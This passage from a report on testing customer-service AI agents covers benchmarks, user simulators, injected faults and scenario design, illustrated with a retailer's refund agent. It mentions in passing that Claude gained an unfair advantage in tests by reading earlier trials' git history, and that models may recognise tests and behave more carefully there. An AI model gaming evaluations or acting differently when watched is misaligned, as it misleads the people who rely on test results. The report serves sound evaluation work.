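The newest version, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, September 2026), tests whether a model can build the agent. It gives the model a business's records, existing software, a spending limit and a simulated client who knows the requirements, then tests the finished agent on customers that the model has not seen. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of these trials, compared with 82.2% for expert-built agents. The models searched the records superficially, hardly spoke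 to the client and delivered the first design that ran. A retailer that asks a model to build its refund agent should therefore expect to volunteer its unwritten rules, because the model may not ask about them.

### Faults and changed formats

Live tools sometimes fail. To imitate this, Rabanser and colleagues wrap each tool call in a small program that triggers a fault with probability 0.2. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate-limit errors and 15% network failures. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty replies. The program then makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault reaches the agent only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a conversation with ten tool calls, there is a 19% chance that at least one fault reaches the agent.

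In this protocol, a call that ends in a fault never reached the real tool, so the agent can safely try again. With real payments, trying again isn't always safe. Suppose the refund agent correctly sends a customer 80 euros. The payment provider moves the money, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout and the retailer's refunds table has no entry. If the agent tries again, the customer receives 160 euros. If it tells her that the refund failed, she may ask for another one next week. The agent should instead look up the payment with the provider, and hand the case to a person if it can't.

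To test this, the retailer needs a fault that lets the payment go through and then withholds the reply. It also needs a mock of the provider's records and a tool for looking them up. The grader has to read those records, because after two payments the refunds table may show only the second. It's better to trigger the fault on purpose, because with random faults the agent would see only about three timeouts on refund calls in ten trials of 50 scenarios with one refund call each (500 × 2.1% × 30%). The retailer can also make the mistake harmless by giving each refund a unique reference number, if the provider ignores a second request with the same number. The test then needs to confirm that the agent's second attempt reuses the number.

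Rabanser and colleagues also change how information looks without changing its meaning. A tool's reply might call a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", give a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00, or wrap the whole reply in an extra layer. At the most severe setting, "basic economy" becomes "Y". A program translates renamed inputs back before a call runs, so the database works as before. Most of the models they tested coped well with these changes and with the faults.

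Dates could still cause trouble for the retailer. If a software update changes 2026-04-03 to the American format 04/03/2026, the agent may read the date in the European order, as 4 March instead of 3 April. For a refund request on 20 April, it would then count 47 days instead of 17 and refuse a customer who is entitled to her money. A human employee could make the same mistake, so fixing the format is the better repair.

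### How an environment can mislead

*Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* reports that, across thousands of simulated scenarios, agents' success depended mainly on the reliability of the environment. Testers can easily mistake a fault in the environment for a weakness or strength of the agent.

One cause is data left over from earlier trials. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from previous trials. Leftover data can also make a good agent fail. Suppose the first trial ends with a correct 60-euro refund and nobody resets the database. In the second trial, the same customer asks for another 60 euros, which brings her 30-day total to 120. The agent correctly asks for approval, but the grader fails it for not paying. Restoring the database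 before every trial prevents this. The reset must also cover the agent's stored notes and the payment provider's mock records.

Trials can also affect each other while they run. Anthropic gives the example of several trials that fail because they hit the same memory limit. If the retailer starts 200 trials at once and its test database accepts only 50 connections, many will fail for a reason unrelated to refunds. Counting them as separate failures would make the agent look worse than it is and the result look more certain than it is.

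Defects in the *harness*, the software that runs the trials and records the results, are harder to spot because they can favour one model. In the talk that Arize recounts, Buleandra described testing a newer model as a data analyst. It scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and Buleandra was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers. The transcripts showed that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is usually harmless, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared. The story comes from a company that sells testing software, but the mechanism is plausible, and Buleandra could not have found the defect from the score alone.

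Answers can also leak into the agent's instructions. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all results for one type of agent because its file of worked examples contained scenarios from the test.

The retailer can catch some of these problems by running two simple programs before each batch of trials. One carries out the reference solution and should always pass. The other does nothing and should fail every scenario in which a customer is owed a refund. If either gives a different result, the environment or the grader is broken. Neither program would have exposed the LIMIT problem, though, so someone still has to read transcripts from both models when a score jumps.

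### When the model recognises the test

Even an environment without defects can give misleading results if the model detects that it is artificial. By 2026, developers and safety researchers had reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and that some then behave differently, often more carefully. The mock shop in τ-bench contains many clues that it is artificial. For example, its 500 customers live on only 20 streets, and every address includes a suite number.

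Suppose the refund agent recognises 30% of trials as tests and always asks for approval in those, but asks in only 90% of the others. Its measured rate is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 90% = 93%. With real customers, it sees no signs of a test, so the rate is 90%. The retailer would expect 7 unauthorised payments per 100 large refunds and get 10. Running more trials would measure the 93% more precisely but would not correct the error.

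More realistic data gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. The retailer can also search transcripts for remarks about testing, but the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. After release, the retailer can compare how often the agent asks for approval in live conversations and in tests. A lower live rate would mean that the test result was too optimistic. This could be because the agent recognised the tests, or because real customers are more persistent than simulated ones.

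## Simulating the people the agent will deal with

A simulated refund conversation needs a source of customer messages. The simplest test would replay the customer's messages from one of the retailer's thousands of old conversations, in the same order. This works for the first message, but the later ones often soon stop fitting the agent's replies.

### Why replaying old conversations fails

When a test replays the customer's side of an old conversation, her recorded replies can stop making sense if the new agent asks something else or changes the order of its answers. Luo and Gao give "yes", "that one" and "how?" as examples of such replies. Suppose an employee asked a customer whether her kettle had leaked from the start, and she answered "yes". If the new agent instead asks at that point whether she would accept a voucher instead of money, her recorded "yes" looks like agreement to a voucher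 she never wanted. If the agent then issues the voucher, the test counts it as the agent's mistake. Replay can also fail when the new agent has improved. For example, if it finds the order by email address, it never asks for the order number, but the recorded customer supplies one anyway.

Employees could play the customers, but Luo and Gao describe this as slow, expensive and inconsistent from one person to the next. Most testers therefore use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer, as in τ-bench.

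### What a user simulator contains

Before each customer message, the software gives the model a description of the customer and the conversation so far, and the model writes the next message. It should see only what a customer would see, which excludes the agent's instructions, tool calls and reasoning. The description needs a goal, the facts the customer knows, a rule for when to reveal them, a manner and a stopping rule. For an impatient customer who has lost her order number, the retailer could write:

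| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get her money back for a leaking kettle. She does not want a voucher or a replacement. |
| Says at once | The kettle leaks and she wants a refund. |
| Reveals only when asked | Her full name, email address and postcode, and that she bought the kettle "about two weeks ago". |
| Does not know | The order number. She deleted the confirmation email. |
| Manner | Writes at most ten words at a time, with no greetings or thanks. Complains if the agent repeats a question. |
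| Stops | When the agent confirms the refund, refuses it or hands her to a person. Leaves if the agent asks for the order number a third time. |

The test database contains a 64-euro order that the simulated customer placed 12 days earlier, and a second customer with the same surname. The agent passes if it verifies the simulated customer's identity, finds the right order without the order number and refunds 64 euros. It fails if she leaves because it kept asking for the number, since it could have searched by email address.

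Without the line about what she doesn't know, a language model may invent a plausible order number to keep the conversation moving. Luo and Gao's simulator answers a question only if the answer is among the customer's known facts. It raises the customer's requests one at a time and stops when it has raised them all.

Luo and Gao build simulated customers from old conversations. Their main rule is that a simulated customer must make every request the original customer made and no others. Tone and wording matter less, because even a fluent customer changes the test by asking for something different. They write instructions from scratch for customers missing from the archive, such as spammers or people trying to break into the system.

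Building a simulated customer from an old conversation also risks including the previous agent's choices in the customer's description. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for speech software that runs on an ordinary processor. The agent chose two models, and the description that an LLM extracted from the conversation listed both as the user's requirements. Similarly, if an employee once talked a customer into a voucher, the simulated customer may ask for a voucher from the start.

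### How 31 simulators compared with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulators resemble people. The Carnegie Mellon University team recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench scenarios. Three separate groups each covered the full set, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

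The team scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six components and averaged them into a *User-Sim Index*. The top simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7, which reflects how closely the three groups of participants resembled one another.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
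| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

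Each of the first four components is the average of the scores on several measures. The score on each measure is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The simulators were generally too cooperative. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one scenario, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. That conversation took eight customer messages, while GPT-4o needed three to play the same customer in full, friendly sentences.

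Such customers make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the scenarios with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. If the retailer saw 77.8% in its tests and 63.6% with its real customers, it would expect about 2,220 failed conversations a month and get 3,640. Four models trained specifically to imitate users gave success rates below the human level, but the researchers attribute this to poor role-play. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

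Models also rated the agent too generously when they filled in the same survey as people about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the scale, and gave it a better overall score, by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The retailer therefore shouldn't take a simulated customer's satisfaction as a sign that a refund went well, and satisfaction is a poor sign of success even in people.

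A model's overall index doesn't necessarily reflect how accurate its success rate is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but its task outcomes were as close to the human results as one group of participants was to another. A retailer that mainly wants to know how often refunds will go wrong needs accurate task outcomes more than a realistic number of thank-yous. More capable models don't necessarily simulate customers better, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, although newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones.

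The participants were also imperfect stand-ins for real customers. They were playing a part, and the researchers used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which someone played it badly. Real customers have their own money at stake and may be less patient, which would make them harder to serve, but they also know what they want and have no instructions to misread. The study used the original τ-bench scenarios, which have faulty answer keys, so the differences between customers are more informative than the success rates themselves.

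### When only the simulator changes

Changing the model that simulates the customer can change an agent's score as much as a new version of the agent might. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in all 115 τ-bench shop scenarios and varied the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer were in between. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the scenarios in training, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that from the effect of its greater ability.

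They then had people play the customers in 18 of these scenarios, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer. That agent averaged 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants, but errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out in these averages. On the scenarios where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Chance explains part of the first difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% fails five runs in a row 59% of the time.

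The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. It succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated figure, but with only 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the scenarios. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

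Simulated customers predicted the agent's success rate least accurately for the groups it served worst. Averaged over difficulty levels, the simulated success rate was off by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the conversations were in English, so a retailer in Berlin would still have to find out whether customers who write German as a second language get fewer of the refunds they are owed.

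Conversations with people and with simulators also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone in 40.0% of the simulated conversations and 62.2% of those with people. Some of the human mistakes probably came from misreading the role. Others were misunderstandings that a good shop assistant would clear up. A retailer that tests only with simulated customers who communicate clearly would rarely see how its agent handles such misunderstandings.

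Even the measured rate of rule-breaking depends on which model simulates the customer. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, counted how often agents in the simulated bank of τ-Knowledge changed a record before verifying the customer's identity. An agent based on Qwen3.5-Flash did this in 32.0% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini as the customer, but in 10.4% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 34.7% with another copy of Haiku as the customer to 41.7% with DeepSeek.

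Lim and colleagues attribute the drop to how the weaker simulator handled the identity check. It did less to advance the check, so more conversations reached a change to the records before the check was complete. This doesn't explain the rise with Haiku.

The choice of simulator also changed which repair seemed worth making. When the researchers gave the Qwen agent written guidance on procedures, its rule-breaking rate fell from 32.0% to 11.3% with the weaker simulator. With the stronger one, the rate went from 10.4% to 11.5%, so the guidance had no measurable effect. A retailer using only the weaker simulator would have concluded that the guidance fixed a problem that the test itself had largely created.

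### Ten planted faults

The retailer would want to check a simulator before trusting it, but those checks can fail. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested such checks by planting ten faults in simulated users. They used real sessions in which people and agents built apps, documents and other files. For each session, they ran a normal simulated user and a faulty one with the same agent, then looked at whether the faulty one scored lower on existing checks. They also showed human raters pairs of conversations and asked which was faulty, a question that guessing would get right 50% of the time.

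The examples below translate the faults into the refund test.

| Planted fault | What it would look like at the retailer | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Excuses the new agent's mistakes but not the old agent's | 53% |
| Carries over a grudge | Keeps complaining after a correct refund, because an employee once annoyed the original customer | 51% |
| Accepts broken work | Is happy with a refund that never arrived | 66% |
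| Stops early | Leaves before the agent has finished | 51% |
| Reveals everything at once | Puts name, email address, postcode and date in the first message | 50% |
| Changes the goal | Asks for a replacement kettle | 57% |
| Drops requirements | No longer minds getting a voucher | 53% |
| Changes style | Writes long, formal letters instead of ten impatient words | 57% |
| Does the agent's work | Tells the agent to search by email address | 51% |
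| Changes language | Switches from German to English | 68% |

The researchers adapted sets of checks from four earlier studies. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults, VISTA caught five, and the behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index caught none. That index is meant for comparing large groups of customer service conversations, so this test differed from its intended use, but the result still shows that simulated users with a good score may have faults. All four sets missed favouritism towards one agent, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some checks even gave higher scores when a fault was present. When every simulated user in a group accepted broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the faulty group higher in about 99% of comparisons.

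Human reviewers averaged 56% accuracy, little better than chance. A customer who reveals everything at once or stops a little early looks normal in a single transcript.

Faults like these also appear without anyone planting them. In one unaltered pair of simulations, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both image files, while the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

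To detect favouritism, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked the agents by how simulated users reacted to them, and compared this with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Together with their other new checks, this detected all ten faults. But they designed the checks in response to gaps they had found, so the checks might miss other faults. The checks were much better at judging a simulator as a whole than at identifying single bad conversations. At a cutoff that let through 5% of conversations with faults in the individual user's goal, requirements or manner, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

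A retailer with one agent has no ranking of real agents to compare against. It can reduce the effect of a simulated customer's bias toward an agent by grading the agent on the refunds table instead of the customer's remarks, but the bias can still make the conversation easier for that agent.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to repeat the test with simulators based on different models and report the range of results. If the agent skips the identity check with all of them, the finding doesn't depend on one model's behavior. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when the agent does well, because most of the simulators in the Carnegie Mellon study erred in the same direction. Averaging results from overly helpful simulated customers doesn't show how the agent would handle an impatient one.

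Besides the woman with the kettle, the retailer can simulate more difficult customers, such as one who refuses the identity check, one who claims that an employee has already approved 140 euros, and one who changes his mind halfway through. False claims are worth testing in separate scenarios. Lim and colleagues cite an analysis of the simulated bank that traced about 4% of failures to agents that believed customers' claims without checking them. Luo and Gao also recommend simulating anxious and unclear customers, but they don't report how agents handled them.

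Telling a simulator to be difficult doesn't reliably make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors, then ran it on 50 scenarios. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But emotional messages became rarer instead of more common, expressions of doubt rose to about twice the human rate, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The average error in the agent's success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

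Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Telling the simulator to be less polite made the simulated success rates more accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but less accurate for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved accuracy by 7.9 points for Indian participants, while the Kenyan equivalent reduced it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. Simulated difficult customers are therefore useful for provoking failures, but the failure rate they produce is weak evidence of how often real customers will have the same problems.

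Some checks on the simulator are easy to automate, because the specification states what the customer knows. A program can flag any transcript where the woman with the kettle gives an order number before the agent has mentioned one, or her postcode before anyone asks. A person or a second model can check whether she asked for anything besides a refund. Before using a simulator, Luo and Gao require that it keep to the original requests, stay in character, write understandable messages, and give materially the same results in repeated runs with an unchanged agent.

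The retailer can test its own checks by planting a few faults, such as a simulated customer who accepts a voucher. If it discards conversations in which the simulator strayed from its instructions, it should apply the same rule to passes and failures. Testers tend to look harder for simulator errors when the agent fails, and discarding only failed conversations would inflate the score.

Simulated results still need to be compared with results from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard scenarios that covers every area. Participants in *Lost in Simulation* needed roughly nine minutes per conversation, so 100 conversations would take about 15 hours. With a success rate near 64%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine points either way. It could reveal a gap as large as the 14 points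 between people and the simulator that most overstated the agent's success, but not a gap of three or four points.

The retailer should recruit people who resemble its customers and don't know the returns policy, so it can't use its own support staff. If it uses some of their conversations to improve the simulator, it needs different ones to check whether the changes worked.

### What simulation can still show

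A failure in simulation is often good evidence. If the agent pays 64 euros to another customer with the same surname, the transcript and the refunds table prove that it can make this mistake, even if the simulated customer behaved unnaturally. The retailer only has to confirm that the simulated customer followed her specification and that a real customer could plausibly say the same things. An absence of failures proves much less, because the simulated customers may never have said what would have caused one.

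Simulation is also useful for comparing two versions of an agent, provided that both are tested with the same simulator. Lim and colleagues recommend this, along with naming the simulator next to any reported rate of rule-breaking. The Qwen result shows that even a fair comparison can lead to the opposite practical advice under another simulator, so the retailer should repeat any comparison that will decide a release, using a second simulator and some people.

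A success rate from simulation is a poor forecast of the rate with real customers until someone has compared the two. For a few rules, the retailer can rely on software instead of the forecast. Lim and colleagues made the software around one agent block any change to a record until an identity check had succeeded. None of the agent's 467 changes then went through before the check, and its success rate did not fall measurably. Like the 100-euro limit in the refund tool, such a block applies to every conversation. But it can't guide the agent in helping a woman who has lost her order number, so the retailer still needs the simulator for that case, and people to check the simulator against.

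## Choosing the scenarios

A simulated customer can ask for anything, so the retailer has to decide which requests to test. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) reports that success rates differed by 15.8 percentage points between customer personas across 64,698 simulated conversations. The retailer could therefore raise or lower its agent's score a good deal by choosing different personas.

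### What each source over-represents

| Source | Example at the retailer | Over-represents | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work | A 60-euro refund on day 12 | Routine requests that staff handled well | Customers who gave up before anyone opened a case |
| Complaints and bug reports | A refusal on day 40, despite the Christmas extension | Severe mistakes that hurt a customer | Mistakes in the customer's favour |
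| Experts' hand-written cases | The coat that a brother bought | Memorable cases and the authors' specialities | Situations that no author has met |
| Cases generated from the policy | A refund request for 101 euros | Written rules, however rarely they matter | Unwritten habits |
| Hostile users | A man who falsely claims that an employee approved 140 euros | Deliberate abuse | Honest confusion |

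Complaints are the easiest source to misread. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. A customer who receives 160 euros instead of 80 is also unlikely to complain, so the retailer has to find that mistake in its own accounts.

Zapier, whose software automates office work, looks for signs that users are dissatisfied even if they haven't complained. In *Turning Fails into Features*, Wilinski and Balocco (2025) report that few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, though more respond if asked just after the agent finishes. Zapier's team also looks for users who repeat a request in different words. Wilinski and Balocco suggest reading the last interactions of customers who left in the past week.

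Hand-written scenarios can cover a narrower range of tool use than they seem to. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, argue that people who start from a story use only the combinations of tools that the story happens to need. They instead began by generating 2,000 plausible sequences of tool calls for each part of τ²-bench, then picked a varied subset and had a model write a scenario around each. The share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%. Gemini-3-Flash passed 82% to 94% of the original scenarios, depending on the part, but only 28% to 61% of the new ones. This drop doesn't measure the effect of coverage alone, because the researchers also made the customers vaguer and planted misleading records.

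### When 20 to 50 scenarios stop being enough

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 scenarios from real failures, on the assumption that early changes to an agent have large effects, which a small suite can detect. If a rewritten instruction raises the pass rate of the retailer's agent from 50% to 80%, the agent will pass about 24 of 30 scenarios instead of about 15. A later improvement from 94% to 96% would add only 0.6 passes on average, too few to distinguish from chance. By then the retailer needs more and harder scenarios, and repeated trials.

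The retailer also can't use a suite of past failures to measure how often the agent fails with ordinary customers, because the suite includes hardly any of them. To measure that, the retailer has to add a sample of finished work.

### Testing both sides of a rule

Suppose the retailer builds its first 50 scenarios from cases where an employee paid a large refund without approval. The right action in all of them is to ask for approval, so an agent that asks for approval of every refund, however small, would score 100%. If 6,000 of the monthly conversations are about small refunds and each approval takes four minutes, staff would spend 400 hours a month approving them.

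Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only whether the model searches when it should could produce a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The team revised the instructions and the tests many times to find the right balance.

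The most informative scenarios come in pairs that differ in one fact. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP, points out that the same cancellation request may need approval or denial depending on the database. At the retailer, a woman asks for a refund on a kettle she bought 12 days ago in one scenario and 40 days ago in the other. Her first message is the same in both, so an agent can't pass both by reacting to her wording.

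Exceptions make the refusal harder to set up. If a rule allows an action when any of the conditions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ holds, a refusal is correct only when all of them fail:

not (C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₙ) = (not C₁) and (not C₂) and … and (not Cₙ)

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, apply this to an airline that permits cancellation on any of four grounds, one of which is insurance that covers the customer's reason. They derive one scenario for each ground and two in which the agent must refuse. In one of these the customer has no insurance, in the other the insurance doesn't cover the reason, and in both no other ground applies. Similarly, the retailer waives its 30-day limit for lost parcels, so a scenario in which the agent should refuse to pay on day 40 must also include a record of delivery. Without that record, an agent that pays may be right.

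### Generating scenarios from rules

A business with no past conversations can still generate a suite of test scenarios. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes a tool that reads the agent's instructions and tool definitions, then writes an opening message and a hidden plan for each simulated customer.

Quan and colleagues generate scenarios more systematically. A model extracts rules from the instructions and tool descriptions and adds others that such a business would probably have, for example that customers may change only their own bookings. For each rule, a program finds or creates a suitable database record. The simulated customer first makes the request plainly. In two further rounds, it uses tactics from a library of 67, such as not mentioning an item that exceeds a limit until the agent asks.

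Two τ²-bench agents, based on the inexpensive models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, broke 89 and 121 distinct rules in 1,512 generated conversations each. In the benchmark's 278 hand-written scenarios, they broke only 5 and 8. The larger number of conversations explains part of the difference, but a random sample of 278 generated conversations would still have exposed about 20 and 28 broken rules. With the DeepSeek model, plain requests exposed only 6 broken rules, so most of the discoveries depended on the customer's tactics.

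About half of the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, and over a third of those that the Qwen agents broke, appeared in neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions. Testing for such rules is the method's main advantage over tests written from the policy alone, but it also lets a model invent business policy. Reviewers judged 12% of the generated test specifications incorrect, including one that would make the agent refuse post-office-box addresses. An employee at the retailer should approve each generated rule before anyone changes the agent to obey it.

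Testing one rule at a time also missed problems. Three other methods, including the hand-written scenarios, found 20 and 25 broken rules that Quan and colleagues' system did not. Most were in conversations with several goals, such as booking a flight and asking for compensation. The retailer therefore needs some simulated customers who want several things in the same chat, such as a refund for a kettle, an exchange for a lamp and a new delivery address.

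Abichandani and colleagues deliberately combine the five most important rules, listing every subset that a customer's request could challenge. This gives at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A model removes the impossible ones, and a database query checks that the records support the expected answer. The retailer's four rules would give 16 combinations: one that challenges no rule, four that challenge one, and 11 that challenge two or more.

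As a policy gets longer, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. *MANTRA* (2026) instead turns the policy into a network of passages, counts how often the scenarios have used each one, and favours the less-used passages when it generates new scenarios.

### Changing one message in the middle

An existing scenario can reveal more if the customer says something different at the right moment. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, describe a method from IBM that works as follows:

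1. The agent and the simulated customer hold several complete conversations. Before each customer message, the software saves a snapshot of the messages, the database and the state of both models.
2. A language model reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message that, if changed, would most alter what the agent does next.
3. A model writes three alternatives that should preserve the customer's goal.
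4. A program compares their meaning with that of the original message and keeps the least similar one.
5. The software restores the snapshot, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue.

In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a booking but couldn't prove that she had insurance, so the agent correctly escalated the case. In the changed version, she supplied an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking even though its records showed no insurance.

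Nakash and colleagues compared 12 full conversations per scenario with eight full conversations and four branches. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, using branches raised the failure rate from 13.6 to 16.2 per 100,000 agent tokens. The number of scenarios with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. More than half of the gain in efficiency came from not repeating the start of each conversation, since restarting at the chosen message without steering the customer raised the failure rate to 15.1.

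The method mainly saves money, though it also finds a few extra weak spots. It can't estimate how often the agent fails with real customers, because it targets the moments when a conversation is most likely to go wrong.

### Hostile customers built from business data

Zhang, Ling and colleagues vary the whole customer in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They turn sellers' operating figures, which were synthetic in this work, into personas with seven adjustable personality traits. They then take five ways in which an agent might fail and derive ten hostile types of customer who might provoke those failures.

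They choose the types with greedy set cover, a procedure that repeatedly adds the candidate that covers the most failures not yet covered. Suppose the retailer worries that its agent will believe false claims, forget an earlier refusal or give in to pressure. A customer who insists three times that an employee approved 140 euros could provoke all three failures, so the retailer would add this type of customer first.

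Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that enrols sellers. A plain version failed with 61% of the hostile personas, and a version that reasoned step by step failed with 50%. Versions that tracked the state of the conversation reached their goal in 75% to 77% of cases, about 37 points more than the plain version. The gap was the same for weaker and stronger models. The team used the results for each type of failure to help choose this design.

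The personality settings are harder to interpret. Changing a trait had a large effect on a measured behaviour (a difference in averages of more than 0.8 standard deviations) in 41% of trait-behaviour pairs, but Zhang and colleagues found a strong linear relationship in only 19%. So doubling a customer's "impatience" setting may barely change the number of impatient messages, or may far more than double it.

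### Turning failures into regression tests

Some scenarios test whether the agent can do tasks that are still hard for it, and Anthropic recommends that these start with a low pass rate. Others, called *regression tests*, are scenarios the agent already passes, which the team reruns after each change to see whether something broke. Their pass rate should stay close to 100%.

A scenario can move from the first group to the second. Suppose the agent helps the woman who has no order number in four of ten trials. The team tells it to search by email address, and it then succeeds reliably over several rounds of testing. The scenario no longer measures progress, but a sudden failure would show that a later change had broken the search.

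Wilinski and Balocco want to be able to turn each interesting failure into a test with one click. This requires recording the tool calls and their results in the format the software uses at runtime. A test can then replay a recorded result instead of, for example, sending a customer's email again.

They also describe a mistake in Zapier's first tests. Most of these checked only whether the agent's next step matched the one recorded in runs of the team's existing model. Stronger models scored worse because they reached the same goal through different steps. A retailer would make the same mistake if it failed an agent for finding an order by email address instead of order number.

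Zapier has since experimented with separating regression tests from very hard "aspirational" cases, such as completing 200 tool calls in a row. Wilinski and Balocco see a score near 100% as a sign that the scenarios have become uninteresting. That makes sense for tests of ability, but an agent should score near 100% on regression tests.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says in *How we build evals for Deep Agents* that it similarly treats every error its staff encounter in daily use as a possible test. It also adapts public benchmarks and writes cases by hand. But it warns against adding hundreds of tests blindly, because developers will adjust the agent to pass them whether or not the behaviour matters in real use. It groups tests by what they measure rather than where they came from. For the retailer, a falling score under "identity check" is more useful than one under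 "complaints from March" because it shows which behaviour got worse.

### Two averages from the same results

Suppose the retailer sorts its 10,000 monthly conversations into three groups and tests the agent on each:

| Group | Share of traffic | Conversations a month | Pass rate | Expected failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 8,000 | 98% | 160 |
| Awkward | 15% | 1,500 | 85% | 225 |
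| Rare | 5% | 500 | 60% | 200 |

If each group makes up a third of the suite, the overall pass rate is (98 + 85 + 60) / 3 = 81%. If the retailer weights the groups by traffic, the rate is 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 60 ≈ 94%.

The 94% is an estimate of the share of conversations that will go well next month, if the simulated customers behave enough like real ones. The 81% is the agent's success rate on a deliberately difficult suite. It can help in comparing two versions of the agent, but a manager who read it as a forecast would expect 1,900 failures a month instead of 585.

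The equal thirds are still useful because a suite of 60 scenarios in proportion to traffic would contain only three rare ones, too few to learn much about them. It is better to test 20 from each group and apply the traffic weights afterwards. The retailer must also keep the weights current. If awkward cases rise to 30% of traffic after Christmas and routine ones fall to 65%, the same agent will fail in 780 conversations a month.

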